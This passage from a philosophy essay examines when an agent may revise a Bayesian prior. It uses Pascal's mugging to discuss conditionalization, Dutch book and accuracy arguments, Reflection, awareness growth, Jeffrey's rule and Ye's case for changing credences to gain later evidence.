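The inconsistency is between her prior and her plan, which she holds at the same time. Without the plan, the bookmaker would not know whether to buy or sell. *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) shows how much the plan matters with the example of Condi, a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credences are 60% for Panama City and 20% for Pensacola, both in Florida, and 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi, both outside it. If she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, conditionalization raises her credence in Panama City to 75%. Suppose she instead allows herself to move to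 either 70% or 80%, without settling which, and leaves herself the same freedom about Mobile if she learns that it did not hit Florida. She is certain to depart from conditionalization, but no series of bets guarantees her a loss, because her prior is an average of the posteriors she allows.

Pettigrew proves that if a plan may allow more than one response to the same evidence, the betting argument requires only that an agent become certain of what she learns. This lets Pascal depart from his prior. According to that prior, once the sky has opened, his credence that the mugger will deliver should be 10⁻⁷. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in ten million that he will jump to one half instead, and that otherwise he will settle at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Weighted by their probabilities, these credences average about 10⁻⁷, so a bookmaker cannot make a sure profit from him, even if he does jump.

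### Aiming at accuracy

A person who never gambles might not care about bookmakers, but she presumably wants accurate credences. Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, conditionalizing is the only plan that maximizes expected accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that Condi measures accuracy as Beddor did, by subtracting the square of the error from 1. If the hurricane has hit Florida, her prior makes Panama City three times as likely as Pensacola. Planning on a credence of 0.75 in Panama City gives her an expected accuracy of 0.75 × 0.9375 + 0.25 × 0.4375, or 0.8125. Planning on 0.7 or 0.8 lowers it to 0.81.

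The proof needs a strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate, by that measure, than any alternative. It also assumes that the agent knows she will learn which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, and that she should maximize expected accuracy as judged by her prior. Some decision theorists reject that last assumption because they allow people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that a planner who is sensitive to risk in this way should follow a different rule.

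The larger difficulty is that the argument uses the prior itself to evaluate plans, so plans that agree with the prior score best. Ira, who is almost certain that the moon is made of green cheese, expects to be most accurate if he updates that opinion by conditionalizing. It would therefore be foolish of him to plan anything else while he holds the opinion, but this doesn't show that he should keep it.

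In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) offer an argument that does not rely on any particular prior. They score an agent's prior together with her plan for updating on evidence, adding the accuracy of her current credences to the accuracy of her later ones. They prove that if the plan does not conditionalize the prior, some other pair of prior and plan would score higher however the world turned out. No pair would score higher in every case than one whose plan conditionalizes its prior.

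In the simplest case, the agent learns nothing. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5 tonight and she plans to raise it to 0.6 by morning. She could instead have a credence of 0.55 at both times.

| | Total accuracy if it rains | Total accuracy if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.6 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 0.55 both times | 1.595 | 1.395 |

Planning to drift upwards is therefore worse whether or not it rains. This holds even if she cares less about tomorrow's accuracy than about tonight's, as long as she cares about both. A sceptic could say that only her accuracy at each moment matters, not the total. Pettigrew and Briggs admit they do not know how to settle this dispute.

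The better pair in the table differs from hers in both the prior and the plan. She could also remove the inconsistency by moving to 0.6 tonight and staying there. The argument shows that she shouldn't combine 0.5 with a planned 0.6, but it gives no reason to prefer either number. Changing the plan to match the prior may even make matters worse. Pettigrew and Briggs cite Susan Vineberg's point that someone who cannot give up an unreasonable attitude may have to choose between being consistent and being reasonable about everything else. Ye adds that changing one's standards can improve accuracy in the long run.

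### When the evidence may be false

The standard versions of all these proofs assume that the agent will become certain of something true. If a projector fools Pascal, he becomes certain of a falsehood. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls this misplaced certainty and points out that it can occur wherever people use Bayesian methods. For example, scientists conditionalize on instrument readings and fossil ages, any of which may be wrong.

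Pascal could be more cautious and treat as evidence only that the sky *seems* to have opened. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that accuracy-based defences of the ur-prior rule need a strong assumption either way. The agent must be rationally certain, independently of all experience, that her evidence will always be true and that she will always know by introspection what it is. Someone who thinks evidence can include facts about the outside world, such as the state of the sky, cannot accept this. Das thinks an accuracy argument is unlikely to succeed even for those who do not count such facts as evidence.

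The assumption matters a great deal in the alley, because Pascal fears that his evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial solution by Miriam Schoenfield. If an agent's evidence might be false, she maximizes her expected accuracy by planning to conditionalize on the fact that she *received* the evidence, not on the evidence itself. Pascal would then ask how likely he was to become convinced that the sky had opened, whether because of an Operator, a projector or a fever. A critic may doubt that Pascal can always follow this plan, since he may be unsure what his evidence is.

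The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested dropping the demand for certainty. Rescorla illustrates Jeffrey's rule with a vase seen in dim light. Before looking, a woman has credence 1/4 that the vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. Looking rules out the other colours and leaves her 99% sure it is green and 1% sure it is blue. If she conditionalizes on "blue or green", the only thing she has become certain of, her credence that the vase is green and a certain fair coin has landed heads is 1/4. Jeffrey's rule keeps her old conditional credences but weights them by her new credences about the colour, which gives 0.99 × 1/2, or 0.495.

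The second answer is clearly better. But the 99% is an input to Jeffrey's rule, so the rule doesn't determine how sure Pascal should be that the sky has really opened. Someone who wants a higher credence in the mugger's claim could get it by trusting his eyes more, without changing his prior about Operators.

### From the plan to the act

Even if the proofs show that Pascal ought to plan to conditionalize, a further argument is needed to show that he ought to carry out the plan after the sky opens. Pettigrew describes the usual argument, which adds three assumptions: agents can always list in advance what they might learn, they must plan a response to each item, and they must then do as they planned. Philosophers have denied each of these. Bas van Fraassen rejected the duty to plan, and Pettigrew himself has rejected the duty to follow through.

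The missing duty comes from a principle that Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence, according to which it is irrational to make a plan and later abandon it, at least when nothing has happened that the planner did not allow for. The principle is plausible for long projects, since a person who often abandoned them in this way would finish few of them. Suppose it costs $50 to dig the first half of a well and $50 to dig the second, and the finished well will be worth $150 if there is water. A woman whose credence in water is 0.8 expects to gain $20, so she starts digging. Halfway down, having learned nothing new, she adopts a more pessimistic prior on which her credence is 0.3. Finishing the well now has an expected value of $45 and costs $50, so she stops, and the $50 she has already spent is wasted.

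Her losses give her a good reason not to change her standards on a whim, and not to start projects she expects to abandon. But they don't show that she should finish digging this well. If 0.3 is the more reasonable credence, her mistake was to start digging, and spending another $50 would add to it. Pettigrew and Briggs make a similar point about someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind in the afternoon and sells them to a friend at a small loss. Never buying them would certainly have been cheaper, but each decision was the best one by his own standards when he made it, and Pettigrew and Briggs see nothing irrational in changing one's mind. They conclude that their theorem cannot show that someone who held a particular prior yesterday must conditionalize on it today.

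Paul's principle also has an exception that Pascal could use. It doesn't bind a planner if something has happened that he failed to allow for, and if Pascal had never thought about burning skies, he had no plan for them.

Other arguments do not depend on planning. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew imagine an agent who has already learned E. She uses her old prior to choose her new credences, but considers only the possibilities in which E is true. Gallow, who thinks that diachronic Dutch book arguments for conditionalization are invalid, has her consider every possibility but stop caring about her accuracy where E is false. Both methods lead to conditionalization, but both assume that she should still use her old prior to decide what to believe after the evidence has arrived. Pettigrew and Briggs doubt this, since the old credences do not take E into account. If Pascal has come to distrust his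 old prior, he has a further reason to reject that assumption.

### Foreseeing a change of mind

In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a principle he called Reflection. Under this principle, an agent's credence in H today, given that her credence in H tomorrow will be x, should be x. If she supposes that tomorrow morning she will be 90% sure of rain, she should, on that supposition, be 90% sure of it now.

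It follows that her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to have each. An agent who is sure to conditionalize on true evidence from a known list satisfies this automatically:

credence in H = credence in E × credence in H given E + credence in not-E × credence in H given not-E

The left side is her prior and the right side is her expected posterior. She may expect the evidence to change her probability, even by a large amount, but she cannot expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

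Bostrom's Pascal can use this rule to check his credences. Suppose again that genuine Operators always open the sky and that Pascal otherwise sees it open one time in a billion. If the sky opens, his credence that the mugger will deliver should be 10⁻⁷, and if it does not, his credence should be 0. The average, weighted by probability, is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻¹⁶, which is his prior. But if he expects his credence to rise to one half when the sky opens, the average is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, five million times too high. This repeats the argument from imagined evidence, using the credence Pascal expects to have in place of his conditional credence.

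Reflection has exceptions. Suppose Pascal discovers that the mugger has drugged his wine, and that there is a 50% chance the drug will make him certain of the mugger's powers by morning. Reflection would require him to have a credence of at least one half in those powers tonight, which is absurd. A bookmaker could exploit him by buying bets on the mugger cheaply from him while he is sober and selling them back at a high price once he is drugged. But the remedy is to lock up his purse before he falls asleep. His sober doubts are reasonable, so a guaranteed loss does not always mean that someone's present credences are faulty.

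Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the counterexamples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. He answers with a more general form of the principle and defends it without Dutch books. In a later version, the agent's prior need only be some weighted average of the credences she might come to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pettigrew proved a dominance theorem for this weaker rule. If the agent's prior is not such an average, some other prior and set of possible posteriors would have been more accurate in every case. Unlike the standard arguments, this one allows that she may become certain of something false.

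Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, distinguishes between foreseeing a change and carrying it out. He argues that rationality does not require Reflection and that the Dutch book argument for it is fallacious. On his view, Ulysses does nothing wrong by predicting that he will be deluded. Under suitable conditions, however, it is irrational to carry out a change that violates Reflection, and conditionalization is a special case of this rule.

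This distinction creates a problem for anyone who plans to revise a prior. If Pascal thinks his leap to one half would be a delusion, he should guard against it, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. If he thinks it would be wise, he should already have a high credence in the mugger given the sign, and the mugger can demand that he reason accordingly. He can't coherently approve of the leap in advance and keep his prior of 10⁻¹⁶. But he can still make a revision he didn't foresee, or recognize now that his prior is too low.

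### Loyalty to earlier beliefs

The ur-prior rule gives no weight to an agent's earlier opinions, since it depends only on her standards and her current evidence. Schwarz (2025), however, argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that she should sometimes keep a belief that her current evidence no longer supports.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a woman builds a machine that makes a perfect copy of her kitchen, with her sitting in it. On Monday, before the machine runs, she is confident that she once went to school. On Saturday there are two women with the same apparent memories, one of whom has never been to school. If people with the same experiences have the same evidence, and if that evidence does not favour either kitchen, a woman who follows the evidence should be only 50% sure that she went to school. Schwarz thinks the original woman should stay as confident as she was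 on Monday. She knew all along that the copy would exist, and she never regarded its existence as a reason to doubt her own past.

He supports this with a simple Dutch book. On Monday she pays 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she went to school. On Saturday, now unsure whether she went, she sells it back for 60 cents, for a certain loss of 30 cents. Her credences have also become less accurate, as she could have predicted. Worse, she could use such machines to manipulate her own beliefs. If she found a lump in her neck and feared cancer, she could have someone make 100 copies of her in which the lump was harmless. Following her evidence, she would become confident that she was one of the copies and therefore healthy, although the copying would have no effect on whether the original woman had cancer.

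One could reply that she has simply lost information, as people do when they forget, and that losing information naturally makes credences less accurate. Schwarz answers that she doesn't have to lose it. She still has her confident belief on Saturday and needs only to keep it, whereas someone who has forgotten how a coin landed has no such belief to keep. This seems right about the kitchen, provided her evidence does not include facts about her past. If it does, following the evidence would also leave her confident that she went to school.

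The case for never changing the prior rests on a real norm of consistency over time. An agent should not revise a belief in response to information that she rationally regarded as irrelevant to it before she received it. In particular, news that she fully expected should not change her mind. Pascal would violate this norm if he woke up with a prior more favorable to Operators, having learned nothing.

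But Schwarz allows that there may be exceptions for agents who have reason to doubt their own rationality, who acquire new concepts or change their epistemic perspective, or who have a chance to improve their beliefs without drawing on relevant evidence. A Pascal who realizes he dropped three zeros has reason to doubt his own reasoning, and one who had never conceived of an Operator before he met the mugger has acquired a new concept.

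## Reasons to revise a prior when the evidence is a surprise

Pascal did not expect the sky to open, so if he revised his prior afterwards, he would be responding to new information. That makes revision permissible, but he still needs a reason beyond his astonishment to think that another prior would be better than the one he has.

### A rating that was badly reasoned

In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers someone who has rated a claim at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Conditionalization takes her to 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky thinks she should instead ask whether the evidence is as strong as it looks, and whether she should ever have said 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a claim is false, evidence this strong in its favour turns up at most once in 10¹⁰ tries. Someone who tested one such claim a day would wait at least 27 million years, on average, to be misled so badly. If it happens to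 her in middle age, she has probably made a mistake somewhere. (The economist Pietro Ortoleva has built a formal rule around a similar trigger.)

Yudkowsky restricts this to claims "distinguished enough to be written down in advance". Someone who records 333 coin tosses has no reason to doubt the prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for her sequence, because she knew she would get overwhelming evidence for some sequence. If her neighbour had posted her that sequence the day before, she should start to suspect the coin or the neighbour.

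Pascal can avoid counting the burning sky twice by assigning a credence to the possibility that he blundered. Suppose he put the probability that the mugger has powers at 10⁻¹⁵, but thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that this was a bad misjudgment and that a competent reasoner would have said one in a million. As before, an Operator always opens the sky, and if the mugger is not an Operator, Pascal has a one in a billion chance of seeing it open.

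| | Before the gap | After the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that he blundered | 1 in 1,000 | about 1/2 |
| Credence in the mugger's powers | about 1 in a billion | about 1/2 |

A single application of Bayes' rule raises both figures, so Pascal has counted nothing twice. But in the lower left-hand cell, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a credence of one in a million already gives one in a billion, which is a million times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. If Pascal had this doubt all along, he has not revised his prior, only discovered that he misreported it. This is the best objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. If evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 is enough to make someone abandon a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is hard to see how 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could have been her honest opinion.

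Yudkowsky answers that nobody can have such doubts about every claim. At most a billion mutually exclusive claims can each have a credence of 10⁻⁹, and there are far more than a billion strange things a stranger might say. If a person raised every tiny credence to allow for her own fallibility, her credences would add up to more than 1. She therefore has to give most claims a tiny credence by default and reconsider only those that something singles out. Yudkowsky says a hypothesis must meet some condition before one starts worrying about overconfidence, but he doesn't say what the condition is. It should require more than a stranger's assertion, since otherwise the mugger could meet it just by making his claim.

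### The lemma and the theorem

Yudkowsky admits that this policy is incoherent and defends it with an analogy from mathematics. Someone asks a woman how likely it is that a statement X follows from axioms she accepts. She can't tell, so she says 50%. He then shows her a lemma, Y, which looks like a consequence of the axioms and plainly implies X. She now gives 90% to "X and Y", which is incoherent because it is more than she gave X alone. But if he asks her about X again, she will say about 91%. She has changed her mind about what her axioms imply, as anyone with limited computing power sometimes must.

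The mugger argues from imagined evidence that Pascal should already believe him. This is like saying, "If I showed you a lemma, you would believe X, so you should believe X now." Nobody has to accept that argument, because imagining a proof is not the same as having one. Yudkowsky insists that he would reconsider his prior only if he actually saw the sky open.

The analogy does not fully justify his refusal, though. If a mathematician thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague will produce a valid proof of X next week, her credence in X should be at least 30% today, even though she has not seen the proof. Pascal can likewise estimate the chance that his rating was a blunder. Suppose he puts it at one in 10²⁰, and the rating he should have given is one in a billion. The product is 10⁻²⁹, and 10⁻²⁹ of 3↑↑↑3 lives is still roughly 3↑↑↑3 lives. So the analogy allows him a lower credence today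 than he would have under a burning sky, but it does not justify one as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and at these stakes almost any higher credence favours paying. If he is right to refuse, the reason must be the leverage penalty or a limit on utility.

The lemma also differs from the burning sky in being a step in the argument for X, which the woman can check. The sky is more like a rumour that somebody has found a proof, since it is not part of any argument about how to rate Operators. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this, since under the burning sky he would "shut up and listen" to the mugger's views on estimating probabilities. He also concedes that his proposal is "formally a tad underspecified". It specifies when to reopen the question of the prior but leaves the answer to whatever good arguments then turn up.

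### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Sometimes the evidence is about how well someone has been thinking. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield describes a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. Her initial credence that she does is 0.5. She reads the dials, reasons correctly, and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that she has probably been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that leaves pilots no better than chance at interpreting dials, although everything feels normal to them.

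Many philosophers think her credence should go back to about 0.5, and this looks like good sense. It is not what conditionalization recommends. Before she boarded, the pilot would have said that the state of her brain in mid-air had no bearing on how much fuel a given set of readings indicates. Her old credence in "enough fuel", given the readings and the warning, was therefore as high as her credence given the readings alone. If she conditionalizes, she ignores ground control. The arguments from expected accuracy and from Dutch books give the same advice. (Some philosophers accept it, and say that a pilot who has in fact read the dials correctly should stay confident.)

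Faulty eyesight causes no such trouble. If a wall looks red and I then learn that my colour vision is no better than guesswork, my credence that it is red falls back to where it was before I looked, and ordinary conditionalization takes it there. One might hope to treat reasoning in the same way, as an instrument whose reading is "the dials support enough fuel". Schoenfield shows why this fails:

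- Learning that an instrument is useless returns a person to the credence she had before she read it. If the pilot is to end up at 0.5 on whether the dials support "enough fuel", she must have started at 0.5.
- But if she started out evenly split on whether those readings support "enough fuel" or "not enough", her credence in "enough fuel", given the readings alone, should have been 0.5 too.
- In that case the readings alone support neither answer. If she realises this, she can't sensibly judge that they support one of them, and the instrument has nothing to report.

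Schoenfield suggests distinguishing two things we might mean by a person's credence. The pilot would have had no opinion about what the dials show if given five seconds, but a firm one if given time to think on the ground. In the short-term sense, she starts out agnostic and treats the results of her reflection as an expert's report, which she stops trusting once she hears about the hypoxia. Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of what real people do, not as a theory of ideal rationality.

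This account fits Pascal quite well. He produced his figures on the spot, for a man who kept pressing him. He could regard them as a quick guess at what he would think after a week of reflection, and the burning sky as a reason to do that reflection. A new figure at the end of the week would then come from his first proper look at standards he already had.

But unlike the pilot, who can go back to the 0.5 she had before she read the dials, Pascal doubts his starting point. If he throws out 10⁻¹⁵, he has no earlier credence to go back to, and the doubt alone gives him no more reason to move up to one in a million than down to 10⁻²⁰.

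### Possibilities that nobody had listed

A prior may also be wrong because it leaves out a possibility. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) gives the example of someone who is choosing between a Surinamese, an Indonesian and an Italian restaurant and has forgotten the Mexican one near home. Philosophers call it awareness growth when a person comes to consider a possibility she had overlooked. As with Meacham's third theory, she has already divided all her credence among the old possibilities, leaving none for the new one.

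Conditionalizing may give someone no hint that she has left out the true hypothesis. Suppose a woman is sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and starts with a credence of 1/2 in each. The coin is in fact fair. Whenever heads and tails are level, her credences return to 1/2 each, and the next toss raises one to 2/3 and lowers the other to 1/3. This will keep happening for as long as she tosses the coin. After 50 heads and 50 tails, she has updated correctly a hundred times and her credences are the same as at the start.

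One remedy is to reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose she had reserved 1%. After the hundredth toss, she realizes the coin might be fair and moves the whole 1% to that hypothesis. A fair coin is about 361 times more likely than either of the biased ones to produce 50 heads and 50 tails, so her credence that it is fair rises to 78%.

Until she thought of the fair coin, however, the catch-all was of little use to her. She could not have said how likely 50 heads were if "something else" was true, and without that figure she couldn't update. It is no easier to say why the reserve should have been 1% and not 20%. And it runs out. The philosopher John Earman complained that each new theory takes its credence from a shrinking store. If she gives each newcomer half of what remains, the tenth gets about one in 100,000. (By the standards of Pascal's alley this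 is a small handicap, which 17 bits of evidence would remove.)

De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, argues that everyone who is less than fully aware ought to include a catch-all anyway, because nobody should be certain about what they have not observed, and denies that assigning it a credence is uniquely hard. Romanovskiy finds no good argument that a catch-all is always required. For those who want one, he favours a version by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that leaves its probability undefined. This avoids inventing a number, but without a probability for "something I haven't thought of", Pascal can work out only how much likelier a trick is than an Operator, not how likely either is.

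A second proposal, which its proponents call reverse Bayesianism, gives a new hypothesis whatever credence it warrants but keeps the ratios between the old ones the same. Suppose Pascal has explained the burning sky as either a hallucination (credence 0.6) or a trick with a projector (0.4), leaving aside his minute credence in Operators. He then realizes it might be a meteor, and gives this a credence of 0.2. The other two shrink to 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio 3 to 2. If he later ruled out the meteor, they would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

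This seems right for the meteor, but not in every case. Suppose it occurs to Pascal instead that the theatre in the next street might be rehearsing with fireworks, and that the mugger is taking advantage of the display. He has known about the theatre for years but had not thought of it. A theatre also owns projectors, and Pascal had thought a trick unlikely mainly because a man in rags could hardly afford the equipment. He might now reasonably give 0.2 to the fireworks and 0.4 each to the trick and the hallucination, so the new possibility has changed how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

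Romanovskiy also rejects Reverse Bayesianism as an exceptionless rule, building on a counterexample by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. But he would keep it as a sensible first step in a longer procedure, because he sees it as the smallest change that makes room for the new possibility. Pascal could make room for the fireworks first and then ask what else the theatre bears on. Michael Strevens has suggested, much like the guideline from de Finetti and Savage, the more drastic step that we draw up the whole list of possibilities afresh and start again from new priors, counting all the evidence so far. This is a lot of work, but Romanovskiy points out that it at least saves the Bayesian from paralysis.

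None of this particularly helps the mugger. When a sight baffles Pascal, he has good reason to look for explanations he has missed, most of which will not involve happy days. Suppose he had never considered that someone might have invented a machine that tears open the sky, and that on reflection he would have put the chance of meeting its owner at one in 100 million. Including the machine raises his figure for seeing a gap without an Operator from one in a billion to 11 in a billion. After the gap, his odds on the mugger's powers are about 1 to 11 million instead of 1 to a million. Revising his prior because of the surprise therefore leaves him believing the mugger less than if he had simply conditionalized.

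### Learning without a sentence to learn

An agent can conditionalize only on a proposition that she has come to believe for certain. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, doubts that there is usually such a proposition. He borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone is about to play a record of an actor reading Shakespeare and knows that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Her credence in each is about 0.5, but as soon as she hears the voice, she is 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound justifies the change, but she can't describe it, and she wouldn't recognise the description if someone else wrote it.

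Jeffrey's rule works here as it did for the vase seen in dim light. Suppose she wonders whether the reader, whoever he is, loved Vivien Leigh. Let her credence that he did be 0.9 given that he is Olivier, who married Leigh, and 0.1 given that he is Gielgud.

- Before she hears the voice: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- Afterwards: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The 0.9 and the 0.1 are the same in both lines. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity and shows that his rule is correct exactly when it holds. If the reader's tone in the love scenes had changed her view of Gielgud's feelings, the rule would give the wrong answer.

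Uncertain evidence of this kind can't by itself explain why Pascal would suddenly believe the mugger. Suppose smoke leaves him only 80% sure that the gap was there. His old credence in the mugger's powers was one in a million given a gap and 0 given no gap, so Jeffrey's rule gives him a new credence of 0.8 in a million. As long as rigidity holds, the new credence is a weighted average of the old conditional ones and can't exceed the larger of them. He will therefore believe the mugger no more than if he had been certain of the gap.

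Jeffrey's wider view, which he called radical probabilism, goes further. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes it as rejecting both an ideal, unbiased starting point for inquiry and the dogma that only new certainties can justify a change of belief. A radical probabilist may also change her conditional credences, and she may move from almost any coherent set of credences to almost any other without having learned anything she could state. A bookmaker can't construct a diachronic Dutch book against her unless he knows in advance how her credences will change. Often she could not tell him, since nobody can plan her reaction to an argument she has not yet thought of. Someone who changes her mind after working through a long calculation has acquired no new evidence about the world, but it would be odd to call her irrational.

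Her revisions are still constrained. She must not expect her credence to rise or fall on average, and it must not swing back and forth forever. If her credence in some claim keeps returning to 0.4 and then to 0.6, a bookmaker who has spotted the pattern can buy a one-dollar ticket from her at 40 cents, sell it back at 60, and repeat. A bookmaker could exploit the woman with the fair coin in the same way, although she has followed conditionalization exactly. A radical probabilist in her place would notice that her credence soon falls back after every rise, and would start giving each toss less weight. She would also notice and adjust if the things she called 80% likely kept happening 90% of the time.

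The obvious objection to radical probabilism is that it gives hardly any guidance. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) says that one of the main challenges is to explain how some judgements can be better than others if probabilities are subjective, and argues that Jeffrey's view can meet it. The view is still of limited use to Pascal, because it removes an objection to revising his prior without giving him a reason to revise it. When the sky opens, it allows him to move from 10⁻¹⁶ to one half, but it equally allows him to move to 10⁻²⁰ or to stay with the 10⁻⁷ that conditionalization gives.

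In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) tries to say when conditional credences ought to change. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and we have bet that all three will land heads. We then learn that Al's coin or Betty's (or both) landed heads. According to Yablo, what we should now think depends on how we found out.

| How we learn it | Al's and Betty's both heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
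| A sign says it is not true that neither landed heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| We see one of the two land heads, but can't tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| We glimpse a coin lying heads up twice, and think it as likely as not that it was the same coin | 3/4 | 3/8 |

In the bottom row, we saw both coins with probability 1/2, in which case both are heads. Otherwise we saw one coin twice, and the other has a 1/2 chance of heads. The probability that both are heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and Cleo's coin halves this to 3/8.

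Conditionalizing on "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" gives 1/6 in every case. Yablo thinks this is right only for the sign, because in the other cases we also get a hint of *how* the sentence is true, and that hint should change our credences conditional on the sentence. His rule is to consider what the observation may have shown us, then average over the possibilities. He applies it even to logically equivalent sentences. A doctor who says "your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken" has strictly said only that it is sprained, yet most patients would start worrying about a break. If the patient thinks there is an even chance that the doctor has detected both injuries, and a break was 50% likely before, it is now 75% likely.

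A traditional Bayesian will reply that we should conditionalize on everything we learned, and that we learned more than the bare sentence. When we see one coin land heads, we learn that the coin on the left landed heads. Conditionalizing on that gives 1/2 for both coins and 1/4 for all three, as Yablo wants, without a new rule. Yablo calls this sort of repair a just-so story. He says that a full description of what we saw would be bafflingly complex, and that nobody had prior credences about it. His objection seems too quick for the single coin, where the description is short and the prior easy, but it is much more convincing for the two glimpses. Our opinion about whether we saw the same coin twice depends on how the coin looked and how long the interval was, and we would struggle to put either into a sentence, let alone one we had considered beforehand.

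The same goes for Pascal. If the fire looks unlike any projection he has ever seen, in a way he can't describe, he may have good reason to settle on a probability higher than the one in a million he would have planned on. How much higher depends on how well he can tell a real fire in the sky from a projection by eye, and he has little experience of doing so.

### Believing in order to find out

Ye gives a very different reason for changing a prior, which is that doing so may lead to better evidence later. Suppose a diner can order a chicken salad she knows is worth 1 to her, or a soup she has never tried, which is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. The salad is better for a single visit. If she is coming back next week, she should try the soup first, because she can order it again if she loves it and return to the salad if she doesn't. Over two visits, this plan has an expected value of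 3, compared with 2 for ordering the salad twice.

Ye applies this to credences. An agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two possible worlds. God offers to tell her which world is actual, but only if she first changes her credences to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye scores a set of credences as the negative of the sum of its squared errors, so a perfect score is 0.

If she keeps her prior, each error is 1/2, and she scores −(1/4 + 1/4) = −1/2 whichever world is actual. If she switches, she scores −(4/9 + 4/9) = −8/9 when the world she now thinks less likely is actual, and −(1/9 + 1/9) = −2/9 when the other is. The two worlds are equally probable on her old prior, so by that prior her expected score from switching is −5/9. After that she knows the truth and scores 0.

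| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Switch to 1/3 and 2/3 | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

She loses 1/18 in accuracy today and gains 1/2 tomorrow. Each change is judged by her current prior, so Ye can accept everything that defenders of a fixed prior say about measuring accuracy and add only that tomorrow's accuracy matters as well as today's.

The result depends on God's terms: the information is complete, it is certain to arrive, and she can get it only by really changing her mind. Weakening any of these terms shrinks the advantage. If God keeps the bargain only some of the time, and otherwise leaves her stuck with 1/3 and 2/3, switching is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above one in five. If she could get the answer just by asking, she should ask and leave her credences alone.

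Ye agrees that the set-up is unrealistic but thinks ordinary life contains milder versions. People are better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their own beliefs, so someone who changes sides may see what was wrong with her old standards. A scientist who is neutral about a theory may not bother to run the experiments that a believer would run, and pretending to believe may not motivate her enough. The reason no longer applies if she is near the end of her inquiry, or if the evidence will arrive whatever she thinks.

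Many philosophers will feel that this is the wrong kind of reason, because a credence should fit the evidence, and one adopted for later rewards does not, even if the reward is more accuracy. Ye first replies that the argument is addressed only to people who judge credences by their consequences for accuracy. Ye gives more weight to a second reply, that such departures from the evidence will become rarer as an inquiry goes on and there is less left to discover.

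There is a more practical objection in Pascal's case. Ye's agent gives up a little accuracy to run her experiment. But if Pascal talks himself into a higher credence so that he will investigate the mugger more keenly, he will also think the offer excellent for as long as that credence lasts, so he should first leave his wallet with someone else. This reason for revising a prior also has little to do with surprise, since it applies just as well when nothing surprising has happened.

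### An ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner makes no logical mistakes and has unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky's lemma could not change her mind, because she would have seen from the start what followed from her axioms. Yudkowsky says that only logically incoherent agents revise their priors in the way he recommends.

God's bargain, however, would be as attractive to her as to anyone if she could change her credences at will. But she would lack the ordinary human reasons Ye gives for thinking such bargains are common, since she would not need to change sides to see a flaw in her reasoning. Ye accepts that the argument may apply only to people who fall short of the ideal, and calls it a contribution to "second-best epistemology".

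Whether an ideal reasoner could overlook a hypothesis depends on what the idealization includes. On one view, she has a credence in every possible proposition, including theories no one has invented yet, so she can never become aware of a new one. Romanovskiy prefers to think of a Bayesian agent as conducting a limited investigation with a limited list of hypotheses, which even a flawless reasoner may have to extend. There is also reason to doubt that any list could be complete. If two ideal reasoners play rock-paper-scissors, each has to predict a move that depends on the other's prediction of her own, so neither can have a perfect model of a world that contains the other.

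Something similar holds for evidence that no sentence captures. If an ideal reasoner knows exactly which signals reach her from her eyes, and already had a credence about every such signal, she can conditionalize on having received them and doesn't need Jeffrey's rule or Yablo's. Jeffrey's examples are of people who don't know which signals they received, and he denied that this made them irrational. Perfect logic would not supply the missing description either, since a flawless logician who heard the record might still be unable to say what made the voice sound like Gielgud's.

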